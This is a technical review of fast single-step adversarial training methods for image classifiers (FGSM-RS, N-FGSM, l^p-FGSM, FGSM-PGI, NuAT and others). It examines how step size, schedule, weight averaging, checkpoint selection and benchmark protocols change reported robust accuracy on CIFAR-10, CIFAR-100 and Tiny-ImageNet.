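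The choice of attack does not explain the change in ranking, since $l^p$-FGSM leads under both attacks in one setting and trails under both in the other. However, in the $l^p$-FGSM paper's own setting, its lead under AutoAttack is only 0.78 points, with standard deviations of 0.58 and 0.45 over three runs. The AutoAttack scores also seem to come from different runs than the PGD-50 scores. FGSM-RS scores 0.00% under PGD-50 in one table and 35.77% under AutoAttack in another, which is very unlikely if the networks were the same.

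A badly chosen $\beta$ is unlikely to explain the deficit on CIFAR-10, where Mehouachi and Jabari used the validation images to choose 0.04 from five values that included 0.01. It may well explain the deficit on CIFAR-100, where they kept 0.04 without tuning it again. Training collapsed late there, and the tested checkpoint was saved before the collapse, so it came from an unfinished run. They say that CIFAR-100 needs a larger $\beta$. The CIFAR-100 deficit is also only 0.59 points under AutoAttack, about as large as the variation between runs, so little can be concluded from it.

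The effect of having different people train the two methods is harder to judge. It should be small, because Mehouachi and Jabari changed only the attack step in the benchmark's FGSM code. They could have checked this by training N-FGSM once on their own machine.

The remaining changes were to the network, number of epochs, schedule, dropout, label smoothing, weight averaging and choice of checkpoint. They were all made at once, so these tables don't separate their effects. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, N-FGSM gained 6.1 points from the move to the shared protocol and $l^p$-FGSM gained 4.3, even though the new network is much smaller. The changes helped N-FGSM more, and both gains are several times the one-point difference between the methods.

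Comparing only robust accuracy also misses any trade-off with clean accuracy. Under the shared protocol on CIFAR-10, $l^p$-FGSM had one point less robust accuracy than N-FGSM but 3.6 points more clean accuracy (82.18% versus 78.59%), so which method is better depends on what the classifier is for. In the authors' PGD-50 runs, by contrast, both methods had a clean accuracy of about 81.7%.

### A stronger variant and its control

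Mehouachi and Jabari noticed that the best single-step methods in the benchmark share two ingredients, a starting point other than the clean image and an output penalty, and they added both to $l^p$-FGSM. The attack starts from uniform noise within the limit, and the training loss becomes

$$L\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}), y\big) + 10 \cdot \frac{1}{C}\,\big\|f(x_{\text{adv}}) - f(x_0)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $x_0$ is the noisy starting image, $x_{\text{adv}}$ the image after the attack, $f$ gives the network's raw outputs and $C$ is the number of classes.

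This variant reached 49.62% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, up from 46.77%, at 1.42 times the training time of plain FGSM. Its accuracy was within half a percentage point of NuAT and LIET, the best single-step methods in the benchmark. On CIFAR-100 it reached 26.40%, the second-highest result among single-step methods, after LIET's 26.64%.

To separate the effect of the $l^p$ step from that of the two borrowed ingredients, Mehouachi and Jabari ran the right control, training the same recipe with an ordinary FGSM step on the same data and with the same three random seeds. One of the three runs collapsed. Its validation accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 47% to 16% at epoch 37, and its best checkpoint scored 39.21% under AutoAttack. The other two averaged 49.34%.

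The control averages 45.96% over all three runs, 3.7 points lower than with the $l^p$ step, and nearly all of that gap comes from the one collapse. In the runs that did not collapse, the $l^p$ step added 0.3 points of robustness, which is within the noise, and about 3 points of clean accuracy. The borrowed components therefore account for almost the whole rise in robustness.

Three runs are too few to establish the remaining claim, that the $l^p$ step prevents collapse. If the $l^p$ variant also collapsed in one run out of three on average, all three runs would still be stable about 30% of the time. Its three CIFAR-100 runs were stable too, which adds a little evidence, but the published results include no FGSM control on that dataset.

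### Other recent method papers

ETA is an example of a method whose parts could also be added to its rivals. Gui and colleagues started with TDAT, which already combined a new starting point, softened labels and an output penalty, and added a rule that scales down the loss on images the network classifies correctly. The rule raised accuracy under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 from 56.85% to 57.63%. It also improved all five existing methods they tried it on. With a stronger version of the rule, N-FGSM rose from 48.68% to 50.63% under PGD-50, and FGSM-MEP, a form of FGSM-PGI, rose from 54.38% to 56.20%. Part of ETA's lead in the main table therefore comes from a rule that the baselines lacked.

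Under the same rule, scaling the loss down to a tenth raised ETA's accuracy under PGD-50 to 61.21%, six points above the best multi-step method in the paper. Gui and colleagues kept the factor at 0.8 for their main results. Their table for the smaller factors has no AutoAttack column, and ETA's lead on CIFAR-100 disappeared under AutoAttack, so the 61.21% may overstate its robustness. They report training time and memory, measured on an RTX 3090, only in a chart.

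*Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LIET, which builds on the finding that single-step perturbations contain information about the correct label that a network can learn to use for its predictions. The figure for LIET's cost on CIFAR-10, 1.31 times that of FGSM, comes from the benchmark by Chao Pan and Xin Yao, who also co-wrote the LIET paper and the paper behind FGSM-UAP and its two variants. Four of the six best single-step methods in their CIFAR-10 table are thus partly their own work. Using a shared protocol limits how far they could favour these methods, but they still have the advantage of knowing how to set them up.

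Teymourian and colleagues compare SORA with more than ten other methods, on six datasets and several kinds of network. The size of SORA's lead depends on which baselines are included. In the main text's table, SORA scores 35.54% under AutoAttack on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, while N-FGSM scores 1.90% and AAER, which adds a penalty to N-FGSM, scores 1.89%. The full results in the appendix include ELLE, which penalises curvature in the loss surface, at 34.60%, and Free-AT at 31.62%. SORA still comes first among the fast methods, but its lead falls from about 34 points to about one. Teymourian and colleagues do mention in the main text that ELLE stays robust on PathMNIST, but object to its higher cost. With another network, SENet-18, ELLE beats SORA by 39.88% to 34.76%, although SORA's score varied by about six points between runs.

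### What authors' tables are good for

Researchers know best how to run their own method. A high score in their paper shows that the method can reach that level with the right settings, while a lower score reported by someone else may only mean that they missed those settings. The baseline scores in the paper are less informative because the researchers have less experience with rival methods. When comparing two competing methods, it is often fairest to take each score from the paper that introduced the method, provided that the network, training recipe and attack match, but they rarely do.

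Authors also test conditions that benchmarks leave out. No one could have predicted N-FGSM's 1.90% on PathMNIST from the usual CIFAR-10 comparisons. On TissueMNIST, another medical dataset, N-FGSM scored 48.15% with the same type of network, slightly more than SORA's 47.06%, so the weakness is not general. Teymourian and colleagues also trained small vision transformers, a different family of networks, on CIFAR-10. Plain FGSM got 21.91% under AutoAttack, and PGD training with two steps got 22.21%. FGSM didn't collapse, so the remedies for collapse had nothing to prevent, and most of them scored about the same.

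The shared protocol also tests only one perturbation limit, 8/255, whereas Mehouachi and Jabari's own AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 cover five limits from 2/255 to 16/255. $l^p$-FGSM beat N-FGSM at all five, by 3.0 points at the smallest limit and 3.4 at the largest, and its lead was narrowest at 8/255. In their separate PGD-50 runs, N-FGSM was slightly ahead at 2/255 and $l^p$-FGSM was 12 points ahead at 16/255. The two sets of runs therefore rank the methods differently at 2/255, but $l^p$-FGSM leads in both at 16/255, where the shared protocol has no results.

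## Experiments that change one training setting at a time

Knowing how much one method's score changes when only its settings change helps in judging a gap between two methods. Researchers have varied the attack's step size and starting point, the schedule, the perturbation limit, weight averaging and several other settings. The effects range from almost no difference to a complete loss of robustness. By comparison, the six best single-step methods in Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results lie within 0.7 points of each other under AutoAttack.

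### Step size and starting point

Wong and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 with FGSM for 30 epochs at a perturbation limit of 8/255, varying the attack's starting point and step size. They averaged the scores over three seeds and measured robust accuracy against PGD-50 with 10 restarts.

| Starting point | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
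| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Uniform noise | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Uniform noise | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Uniform noise | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Another experiment varied the step size from 1/255 to 16/255 with the noisy start. Robustness rose up to 10/255, and training collapsed above 11/255. The best step size is very close to the ones that fail, so a change to another training setting could easily make training collapse.

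A little arithmetic shows what the step size changes. The noise starts each pixel value somewhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the step moves it by $\alpha$, and clipping stops it at the limit. If the direction of the step doesn't depend on the noise, a share $\alpha/2\varepsilon$ of the values end up exactly at the limit, and the average movement in the direction of the step is

$$\alpha - \frac{\alpha^2}{4\varepsilon}.$$

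With a step of 8/255, half of the values reach the limit and the average movement is 75% of $\varepsilon$. These figures rise to 62.5% and 86% at 10/255, to 75% and 94% at 12/255, and to 100% for both at 16/255. Wong and colleagues suspected that networks overfit when every perturbation lies on the boundary. That can't be the whole explanation, because training already collapsed at 12/255, where a quarter of the values stay inside the limit. The collapse also fits Andriushchenko and Flammarion's view that random starts help partly by making perturbations smaller, because the average movement at 12/255 is already close to $\varepsilon$.

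The effect of the step size also depends on the starting point. Wong and colleagues tested both on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a perturbation limit of 0.3 and ten seeds per setting. Doubling the step from 0.15 to 0.30 raised average robust accuracy from 72.9% to 86.2% with uniform noise. With an older, more restricted random start, the same change lowered it from 34.6% to 26.5%. Results with the older start varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations over 30 points, so the 8-point fall is weak evidence that the larger step reduces robustness.

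When no run collapses, the type of starting point matters much less. Jia and colleagues compared three kinds of random noise on CIFAR-10 and found AutoAttack scores between 41.29% and 42.37%. FGSM-PGI's stored perturbations, without its output penalty, reached 43.26%. The complete method reached 49.00% in their main comparison, so most of its advantage over FGSM with a random start seems to come from the penalty. The only starting point that made a large difference was FGSM-SDI's trained generator. It reached 47.91% but raised training time from 51 minutes to 83.

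### Why FGSM-RS scores both 42.20% and 0.00%

Jia and colleagues report two AutoAttack results for FGSM-RS, 42.20% in this comparison and 0.00% in their main table. Each comes from a ResNet-18 trained for 51 minutes, so the runs probably had the same 110-epoch schedule.

The most likely difference is the step size. Jia and colleagues used the original settings for their main results, which for FGSM-RS means a step of 10/255. When they discuss starting points, they write that random starts avoid collapse with an "appropriate step size" but don't give the value. The clean accuracies suggest that it was smaller. FGSM-RS had 86.65% clean accuracy in the comparison of starting points and 83.82% in the main results, and a weaker training attack usually leaves clean accuracy higher. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, clean accuracy was 1.5 points higher with a step of 8/255 than with 10/255.

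This isn't certain, because Jia and colleagues' formula for FGSM-RS also gives a step size of 10/255. Both runs may have used that step size and differed only by chance. Gui and colleagues' FGSM-RS results vary widely enough to show that chance could produce a difference this large.

In a third result for the same network, the paper reports that FGSM-RS scored 42.92% with a shorter schedule. This reduces FGSM-LAW's lead from 49 points in the main results to 4 points.

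### Schedule length

That third result comes from a full set of runs in which the learning rate rises and then falls. FGSM-RS took 15 minutes (about 30 epochs) instead of 51. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at the last checkpoint for both schedules.

| Method | 110 epochs | About 30 epochs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-LAW | 49.22% | 46.93% | −2.3 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.00% | 46.65% | −2.4 |
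| PGD | 48.93% | 46.83% | −2.1 |
| NuAT | 48.70% | 46.33% | −2.4 |
| FGSM-SDI | 47.91% | 46.21% | −1.7 |
| GAT | 46.56% | 45.24% | −1.3 |
| GradAlign | 42.63% | 43.06% | +0.4 |
| Free-AT | 41.17% | 40.30% | −0.9 |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 37.15% | 35.66% | −1.5 |
| FGSM-RS | 0.00% | 42.92% | +42.9 |

The two schedules differ in shape and peak learning rate as well as length, but the order of the methods hardly changes. PGD and FGSM-PGI swap places, and FGSM-RS moves from last to eighth. Most methods score one to two and a half points lower with the shorter schedule, which is more than the gaps between the top four. Comparing scores from different schedules would therefore be misleading, even for methods that never collapse.

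Li, Jana and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, trained FGSM-RS with 25 random seeds for up to 100 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten after epochs 50 and 75 and stopping each run when it collapsed. All 25 runs collapsed before epoch 70. Runs that ended before the first cut in the learning rate were undertrained. Runs that got past it were consistently more robust, just before they collapsed, than FGSM-RS on its usual 30-epoch schedule. The longer schedule would therefore have produced better networks if training had stayed stable.

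A short schedule can hide this instability by ending before the collapse. In one of Li and colleagues' longer runs, FGSM-RS collapsed after about 15,000 batches, while a 30-epoch run on CIFAR-10 has only about 11,700. The two runs use different learning rates, so the collapse wouldn't necessarily come at the same batch in both, but the short run has far less time to fail.

A good final score, or even a test after every epoch, can also hide a collapse from which the network recovers. Li and colleagues tested two 30-epoch runs after every 10 batches during the last five epochs. One collapsed at around epoch 26 and did not recover. The other also lost its robustness suddenly but regained it within a few batches, so it had appeared robust when tested once per epoch.

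They then tested whether recovery was the important part. They removed the random start and trained on PGD examples for a few batches whenever validation accuracy dropped suddenly. Plain FGSM still collapsed repeatedly, but it recovered each time and ended with a robust network. Adding the random start back made the collapses much rarer, but it wasn't essential in these experiments.

Li and colleagues' result doesn't apply to every long schedule. Gui and colleagues report two FGSM-RS runs that were still robust at the end of 110 epochs. Their schedule keeps the learning rate high until epoch 100, while Li and colleagues cut it at epoch 50. Li and colleagues think small learning rates make collapse more likely, which could explain the different results. But the schedule can't explain every failure, because some of Li and colleagues' runs failed before the first cut.

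### Perturbation size

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) showed that a random start doesn't prevent collapse once the perturbation limit is large enough. *Fast Adversarial Training with Smooth Convergence* (Zhao et al., 2023), which introduced FGSM-RS-CS, still described collapse at large limits as a problem for earlier fast methods. N-FGSM and $l^p$-FGSM have since been trained successfully at 16/255, so these results are no longer good evidence against single-step training in general. But they still matter for FGSM-RS, whose score at 8/255 is a poor guide to its score at 12/255.

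The perturbation limit can also change the ranking of methods that don't collapse. On ImageNet, under PGD-50 with 10 restarts, Wong and colleagues' FGSM-RS scored 43.43% at 2/255 and Free-AT scored 43.28%. At 4/255, Free-AT led by 31.08% to 30.18%. Both gaps are small, so this is weak evidence of a real reversal. Raising the limit strengthened both the training and test attacks, which lowered each method's accuracy by 12 or 13 points.

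Some methods also change their attack as the limit grows. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting* explains in its supplement that LIET clips perturbations at a limit of 8/255 but not at larger limits, to produce stronger attacks. A graph of LIET's accuracy against the limit therefore shows the effect of changing both the limit and the clipping, and so would a comparison with a method that always clips.

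### Weight averaging in PGD training

Weight averaging keeps a second set of weights, $\bar\theta$, and updates it after every batch:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta.$$

With the decay rate $\tau = 0.9995$ that Pan and Yao used, each new set of weights contributes 0.05% to the average. In their CIFAR-10 results, adding weight averaging to PGD training raises accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.33% to 50.49% and increases training time by about 1%. The gain of 6.2 points is about nine times the spread among the six best single-step methods.

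However, Pan and Yao also write that they applied weight averaging to every method, which is hard to reconcile with a separate entry for PGD with averaging. Their memory measurements suggest that the entry labelled only "PGD-AT" didn't use it. Its peak memory use on CIFAR-10 was 1.30 GB, compared with 1.39 GB for the averaged version and for plain FGSM. The difference is also 0.09 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, whose images have four times as many pixels, so the extra memory depends on the size of the network rather than the images. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, which take up 0.045 GB, so 0.09 GB is enough for an averaged copy and one more temporary copy. PGD-AT also has the lowest memory use of all the methods on all three datasets. This evidence is indirect, but it could be checked against the configuration files in the benchmark's code.

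If this reading is right, PGD-AT is the wrong baseline for the single-step methods, because they all used averaging. N-FGSM beats PGD-AT by 3.4 points but trails the averaged version of PGD-AT by 2.7. Pan and Yao mostly use the averaged version in their discussion, but they write in their abstract that single-step methods can "match or surpass PGD-AT robustness".

The 6.2-point difference may also overstate how much averaging helps PGD training in general. Jia and colleagues' PGD network reached 48.93% without averaging, 4.6 points more than the benchmark's. It used a different schedule, and their paper doesn't mention label smoothing. In the benchmark, averaging may therefore have made up for a schedule that suited PGD poorly. The two benchmark configurations could also differ in other ways.

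Jia and colleagues measured a much smaller effect for FGSM-PGI, a stable single-step method. Ordinary averaging raised its result at the last checkpoint from 49.00% to 49.08%. The benchmark doesn't include any single-step method both with and without averaging, so it can't show whether its recipe gives such methods a larger gain.

### Weight averaging after a collapse

Two findings about weight averaging and catastrophic overfitting seem to contradict each other. Jia and colleagues added two existing kinds of weight averaging to FGSM-RS, and both averaged networks had 0% accuracy under every attack. But when plain FGSM collapsed in Pan's experiment, the ordinary weights fell from 44% to 11% accuracy under PGD-10 within 100 batches, while the averaged weights stayed between 44% and 46%.

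The main difference is how long after the collapse they tested the network. At Pan's decay rate, robust weights from before the collapse still make up 95% of the average 100 batches later, 38% after five epochs, and 1% after 24 epochs. Jia and colleagues tested the last checkpoint of a 110-epoch run. If their network collapsed at around epoch 40, as one of Li and colleagues' did, the robust weights would have had almost no influence by the end.

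This delay may not explain everything, because some averages seem to stay robust for longer. Pan examined 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from the benchmark's published logs. In four of them the average collapsed too, 6 to 24 epochs after the ordinary weights. In the other seven the average was still robust when training ended, though some of those runs may have collapsed too late for the average to collapse before then. On CIFAR-100, the average collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could reconstruct, 1 to 29 epochs after the ordinary weights.

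Pan's explanation is that the weights drift in directions that barely affect the training loss. Averaging cancels much of this drift unless the weights keep moving the same way, in which case the average eventually follows. Pan argues that the drift usually has no consistent direction in methods with output penalties, but does in plain FGSM. Jia and colleagues' result fits this account because FGSM-RS has no output penalty either, although Pan's mathematical argument is only informal.

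An averaged network could also appear to have failed because of its batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale the network's internal values using statistics collected during training, which may not suit the averaged weights. Pan's averaged networks did no better than chance until he recalculated the statistics on 4,096 training images. This problem doesn't explain Jia and colleagues' 0%, because their averaged networks still had about 85% clean accuracy.

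Jia and colleagues solve this by leaving the bad weights out of the average. They compare the network's accuracy on adversarial and clean training images and skip updating the average when the two are too close, since this suggests that the training attack has stopped working. The averaged FGSM-RS network then scored 46.53% under AutoAttack, and training took one minute longer. The same training method can therefore score 0% or 46.53% with weight averaging, depending on which weights are averaged.

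### Checkpoint selection

Choosing an earlier checkpoint can restore robust accuracy after a run collapses. Wong and colleagues tested the network every epoch with a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images and stopped when accuracy suddenly dropped. This raised robust accuracy from 0.00% to 38.86% for plain FGSM, and from 0.00% to 40.38% for FGSM-RS with a 16/255 step. But clean accuracy was about 71%, compared with about 85% for the complete runs. The stopped runs had used roughly two thirds of the normal training time, so the learning rate was still well above zero and the networks were not fully trained.

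The choice between the best and last checkpoints matters much less for stable runs. With ordinary averaging, FGSM-PGI scored 49.23% under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 49.08% at its last. In Jia and colleagues' runs with the shorter schedule, both checkpoints had the same AutoAttack score for every method, probably because the learning rate had fallen to almost zero by the end.

Selecting the best checkpoint on validation images can still yield a model with little robustness. Pan trained a new single-step method with four seeds, before adding the safeguard that resets the weights after a collapse. Two of the runs collapsed, and their checkpoints with the best validation accuracy under PGD-10 had only about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. These checkpoints had clean accuracy above 92%, compared with about 80% for the two runs that did not collapse, and this gap should have been a warning.

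Weaker validation attacks are even riskier. After the collapse that Pan studied in detail, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, while PGD-10 broke the network. Anyone selecting checkpoints with the three-step attack would have chosen the collapsed network over the robust one.

### Output penalties

The runs Jia and colleagues used to time GAT's and NuAT's output penalties also show whether a single-step method needs those penalties in both the training loss and the attack.

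| Penalty | Where it is used | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.23% | 42.37% | 51 min |
| GAT's | Loss only | 51.26% | 45.74% | 73 min |
| GAT's | Loss and attack | 50.96% | 46.56% | 102 min |
| NuAT's | Loss only | 50.78% | 47.06% | 73 min |
| NuAT's | Loss and attack | 49.79% | 47.36% | 102 min |

Adding NuAT's penalty to the loss raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.7 points and took 22 more minutes. Using it in the attack as well took another 29 minutes, added only 0.3 points, and lowered accuracy under PGD-50 by one point. GAT's penalty shows the same pattern, although removing it from the attack lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.8 points. Leaving the penalty out of the attack looks worthwhile when training time is short. The published versions of GAT and NuAT may therefore look slower than they need to be.

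The 0.3-point difference could easily be noise. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, NuAT's standard deviation on CIFAR-10 was 0.18 points. If it were the same here, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.25 points.

The strength of a penalty can matter more than its position. Pan combined a nuclear-norm penalty like NuAT's with a second output penalty. On CIFAR-10, the method worked well with a nuclear-norm weight of 4.0. On CIFAR-100, the same weight gave 11.2% accuracy under AutoAttack in one run, while a weight of 1.0 gave an average of 26.1%. The effect can be small within a reasonable range of weights. Jia and colleagues tried six weights for FGSM-LAW's penalty, which gave scores between 48.71% and 49.22%, and kept the one with the highest test score. With that weight, FGSM-LAW beats FGSM-PGI by 0.22 points, but it would have scored lower than FGSM-PGI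 with three of the other five.

### Data augmentation

Jia and colleagues also added four kinds of data augmentation to a single-step method, and the benefit depended heavily on the attack used for testing. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, raised accuracy under PGD-50 from 44.23% to 48.95%. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by only half a point, and clean accuracy fell by 5.7 points. Reporting only the PGD scores would make CutMix look far more useful than it was.

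Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each image, had the largest effect under AutoAttack, a gain of 1.4 points. But it added only 0.6 points when Jia and colleagues applied it to a version that already had their output penalty. Adding 1.4 points to the score of a baseline trained without Cutout therefore can't correct for the difference.

### Effect sizes

The table shows the change in robust accuracy in percentage points, on CIFAR-10 unless otherwise noted. Most of the AutoAttack figures from Jia and colleagues come from single runs, so changes below about half a point may be noise.

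| Change | Method | Effect | Attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean start to uniform noise | FGSM | +44.0 | PGD-50 | Wong and colleagues |
| Step of 8/255 to 10/255 | FGSM-RS | +2.1 | PGD-50 | Wong and colleagues |
| Step of 10/255 to 16/255 | FGSM-RS | −46.1 | PGD-50 | Wong and colleagues |
| 110 to about 30 epochs, with a new schedule shape | FGSM-RS | +42.9 | AutoAttack | Jia and colleagues |
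| Same change of schedule | Nine other methods | −2.4 to +0.4 | AutoAttack | Jia and colleagues |
| Limit of 2/255 to 4/255, ImageNet | FGSM-RS | −13.3 | PGD-50 | Wong and colleagues |
| Same change of limit, ImageNet | Free-AT | −12.2 | PGD-50 | Wong and colleagues |
| Weight averaging | PGD | +6.2 | AutoAttack | Pan and Yao |
| Weight averaging | FGSM-PGI | +0.1 | AutoAttack | Jia and colleagues |
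| Weight averaging, last checkpoint | Collapsed FGSM-RS | 0.0 | AutoAttack | Jia and colleagues |
| Selective weight averaging | Collapsed FGSM-RS | +46.5 | AutoAttack | Jia and colleagues |
| Stopping before the collapse | Plain FGSM | +38.9 | PGD-50 | Wong and colleagues |
| Last to best checkpoint | FGSM-PGI with averaging | +0.2 | AutoAttack | Jia and colleagues |
| Adding NuAT's penalty to the loss | Single-step | +4.7 | AutoAttack | Jia and colleagues |
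| Removing the penalty from the attack | NuAT-style | −0.3 | AutoAttack | Jia and colleagues |
| Removing the penalty from the attack | GAT-style | −0.8 | AutoAttack | Jia and colleagues |
| Adding Cutout | Single-step | +1.4 | AutoAttack | Jia and colleagues |

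## Benchmarks that train every method for the same number of epochs

Changing the training settings can move a score by more than the gap between two methods, so in a shared-protocol benchmark, one team trains every method with the same network, schedule and data, then tests them all with the same attacks. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021), which studied adversarial training in general, reported that ordinary choices such as weight decay, batch size and early stopping could "override the gains from the methods themselves". It also warned that running each method's released code is no fairer, because unsuitable settings can hide a real improvement.

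Two teams have since compared fast methods this way: Jia and colleagues in 2023, and Pan and Yao in April 2026 with their FastAT Benchmark.

### The two protocols

Jia and colleagues trained ten methods, including PGD and their own FGSM-LAW, on a single type of graphics card with the same schedule. They took method-specific settings, such as the penalty weight, from the paper that introduced each method. Pan and Yao rewrote over twenty methods in one codebase so that differences in data loading or evaluation code could not affect the results. Each of their runs reads one configuration file with the common settings and another for the method.

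| | Jia and colleagues | Pan and Yao |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | 10 | 21 |
| Network | ResNet-18; PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet | the same |
| Epochs | 110 | 100 |
| Learning rate | 0.1, divided by ten after epochs 100 and 105 | one cycle, peak 0.1 |
| Label smoothing | none mentioned | 0.4 |
| Weight averaging | only in FGSM-LAW | all methods except, apparently, one PGD entry |
| Checkpoint tested | last | best PGD-10 accuracy on validation images |
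| Runs per method | no number given | 3 |

RobustBench, an existing public leaderboard for robust models, tests them with AutoAttack under common perturbation limits, so the measurements are comparable. But Pan and Yao found it unsuitable for ranking training methods, because the people who submit models choose their own network, schedule and data. The leading entries range from ResNets to vision transformers, and some were trained on hundreds of millions of generated images. The leaderboard therefore shows which model is most robust, but not whether the training method, the network or the extra data made it robust. Pan and Yao also worry that so many generated images weaken the separation between training and test data and inflate the scores. Their benchmark bans outside data, so it can't show which fast methods would benefit most from extra images.

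### Where the two studies agree

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for the main methods. In each pair of columns, "J" is Jia and colleagues and "PY" is Pan and Yao.

| Method | CIFAR-10, J | CIFAR-10, PY | CIFAR-100, J | CIFAR-100, PY | Tiny-ImageNet, J | Tiny-ImageNet, PY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 48.93% | 44.33% | 25.58% | 21.44% | 12.84% | 17.04% |
| PGD with averaging | – | 50.49% | – | 26.90% | – | 19.77% |
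| NuAT | 48.70% | 50.10% | 11.55% | 14.41% | 9.56% | 10.20% |
| LIET | – | 49.99% | – | 26.64% | – | 19.88% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.00% | 49.89% | 25.42% | 26.29% | 15.50% | 19.55% |
| FGSM-UAP | – | 49.44% | – | 25.84% | – | 18.90% |
| FGSM-LAW | 49.22% | – | 25.78% | – | 16.43% | – |
| GAT | 46.56% | 49.15% | 19.51% | 22.06% | 9.74% | 11.33% |
| FGSM-RS-CS | – | 48.64% | – | 26.20% | – | 18.74% |
| GradAlign | 42.63% | 47.99% | 16.45% | 25.37% | 14.28% | 17.87% |
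| FGSM-SDI | 47.91% | – | 25.19% | – | 14.10% | – |
| N-FGSM | – | 47.77% | – | 24.86% | – | 18.79% |
| Free-AT | 41.17% | 44.34% | 18.57% | 21.76% | 7.34% | 13.51% |
| FGSM-RS | 0.00% | 43.09% | 0.00% | 21.42% | 0.00% | 16.33% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 37.15% | 38.33% | 14.34% | 18.83% | 8.10% | 11.94% |
| ELLE | – | 32.46% | – | 21.21% | – | 18.81% |

Eight methods appear in both studies. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are:

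$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of methods and $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. The correlation between the two studies is 0.90 on CIFAR-10, 0.86 on CIFAR-100 and 0.48 on Tiny-ImageNet. With only eight methods, a correlation of 0.48 could easily arise by chance. These figures use the benchmark's PGD entry with weight averaging, because its single-step methods also use weight averaging. With the other PGD entry, the CIFAR-10 correlation falls to 0.69, so one doubtful baseline changes the result considerably.

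The most useful result found in both studies is FGSM-PGI's high ranking among the seven single-step and Free-AT entries they share. In Jia and colleagues' results, it comes first on all three datasets. In Pan and Yao's results, it comes first on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet and is 0.2 points behind NuAT on CIFAR-10. Pan and Yao's study is an independent check, because members of Jia's team invented FGSM-PGI and Pan and Yao's own methods compete with it.

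NuAT's results are also similar in both studies. It is close to the top on CIFAR-10 but drops to 11.55% and 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where FGSM-PGI has about 26%. Jia and colleagues also tested NuAT with weight averaging and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which brings its recipe closer to the benchmark's. This version scored 50.54% on CIFAR-10 and 15.11% on CIFAR-100, within a point of Pan and Yao's 50.10% and 14.41%.

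Teymourian and colleagues, who ran a third shared-protocol comparison for their SORA paper, traced NuAT's trouble with many classes to the weight on its penalty. NuAT's inventors generally set this weight to 4, which suits datasets with about ten classes, but Teymourian and colleagues found that training collapses with more classes. When they lowered the weight to 1, NuAT scored 22.19% on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, the best result of any single-step method in their comparison and 0.7 points below PGD-10 training.

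Even with the lower weight, NuAT averaged only 10.32% on Tiny-ImageNet in Teymourian and colleagues' runs, which used the same network as the other two studies. On the same dataset, Pan's method with two output penalties reached about 20.5% with a nuclear-norm weight of 1, but only 7.8% with a weight of 4. Because the first two studies both used NuAT's default weight, their agreement is good evidence that NuAT fails on CIFAR-100 at that weight, but not evidence about how it performs with a better one.

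Even the good CIFAR-10 result depends on the network. With the weight of 4, NuAT scored 45.90% on a PreActResNet-18 in Teymourian and colleagues' experiments, the best single-step result, but averaged 18.60% on a ResNet-18, which differs mainly in the order of the operations inside each block.

### Why FGSM-RS has 0.00% in one study and 43.09% in the other

FGSM-RS's results differ more between the two studies than any other method's. It has no robustness on any dataset in Jia and colleagues' main results, but its robustness in the benchmark is 43.09%, 21.42% and 16.33%.

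The protocols explain most of this. Jia and colleagues test the last checkpoint without averaging weights, so a run that collapses and doesn't recover scores zero. Pan and Yao test averaged weights, which can stay robust long after the ordinary weights have collapsed, and they pick the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. Either choice can let a method score well even if its training collapses.

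Plain FGSM shows how strong this protection is. It scores 37.28% in the benchmark, but when Pan retrained it under the same protocol with three seeds, the ordinary weights collapsed in every run, between epochs 19 and 21. Pan describes the benchmark score as rescued by the average. The score's small standard deviation of 0.30 points makes plain FGSM look stable but mediocre, when in fact training fails every time and only the averaged weights remain usable.

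Both protocols are reasonable. Jia and colleagues measure the network a method produces at the end of training, and Pan and Yao measure the best network a careful user could get from it. But most of these methods are meant to prevent collapse, and a benchmark that includes a remedy for collapse in its shared training settings can't show how well a method does this on its own.

Whether FGSM-RS collapses also depends on chance and the network. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10, it scored 38.4% in Jia and colleagues' own experiments, so it did not collapse there. Teymourian and colleagues report 42.48% with a PreActResNet-18 but an average of 14.15% with a ResNet-18. Two runs at zero and one at about 42.5% would produce that average and its reported standard deviation of 20.01.

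### Does the order hold across datasets?

Pan and Yao write that the relative rankings are "broadly preserved across datasets". Their tables give AutoAttack scores for 20 methods on all three datasets, which is enough to check this claim. The second column of correlations leaves out NuAT, GAT, FGSM-PCO and ELLE, the four methods whose rankings change the most.

| Datasets | All 20 methods | Without those four |
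|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet | 0.84 | 0.91 |

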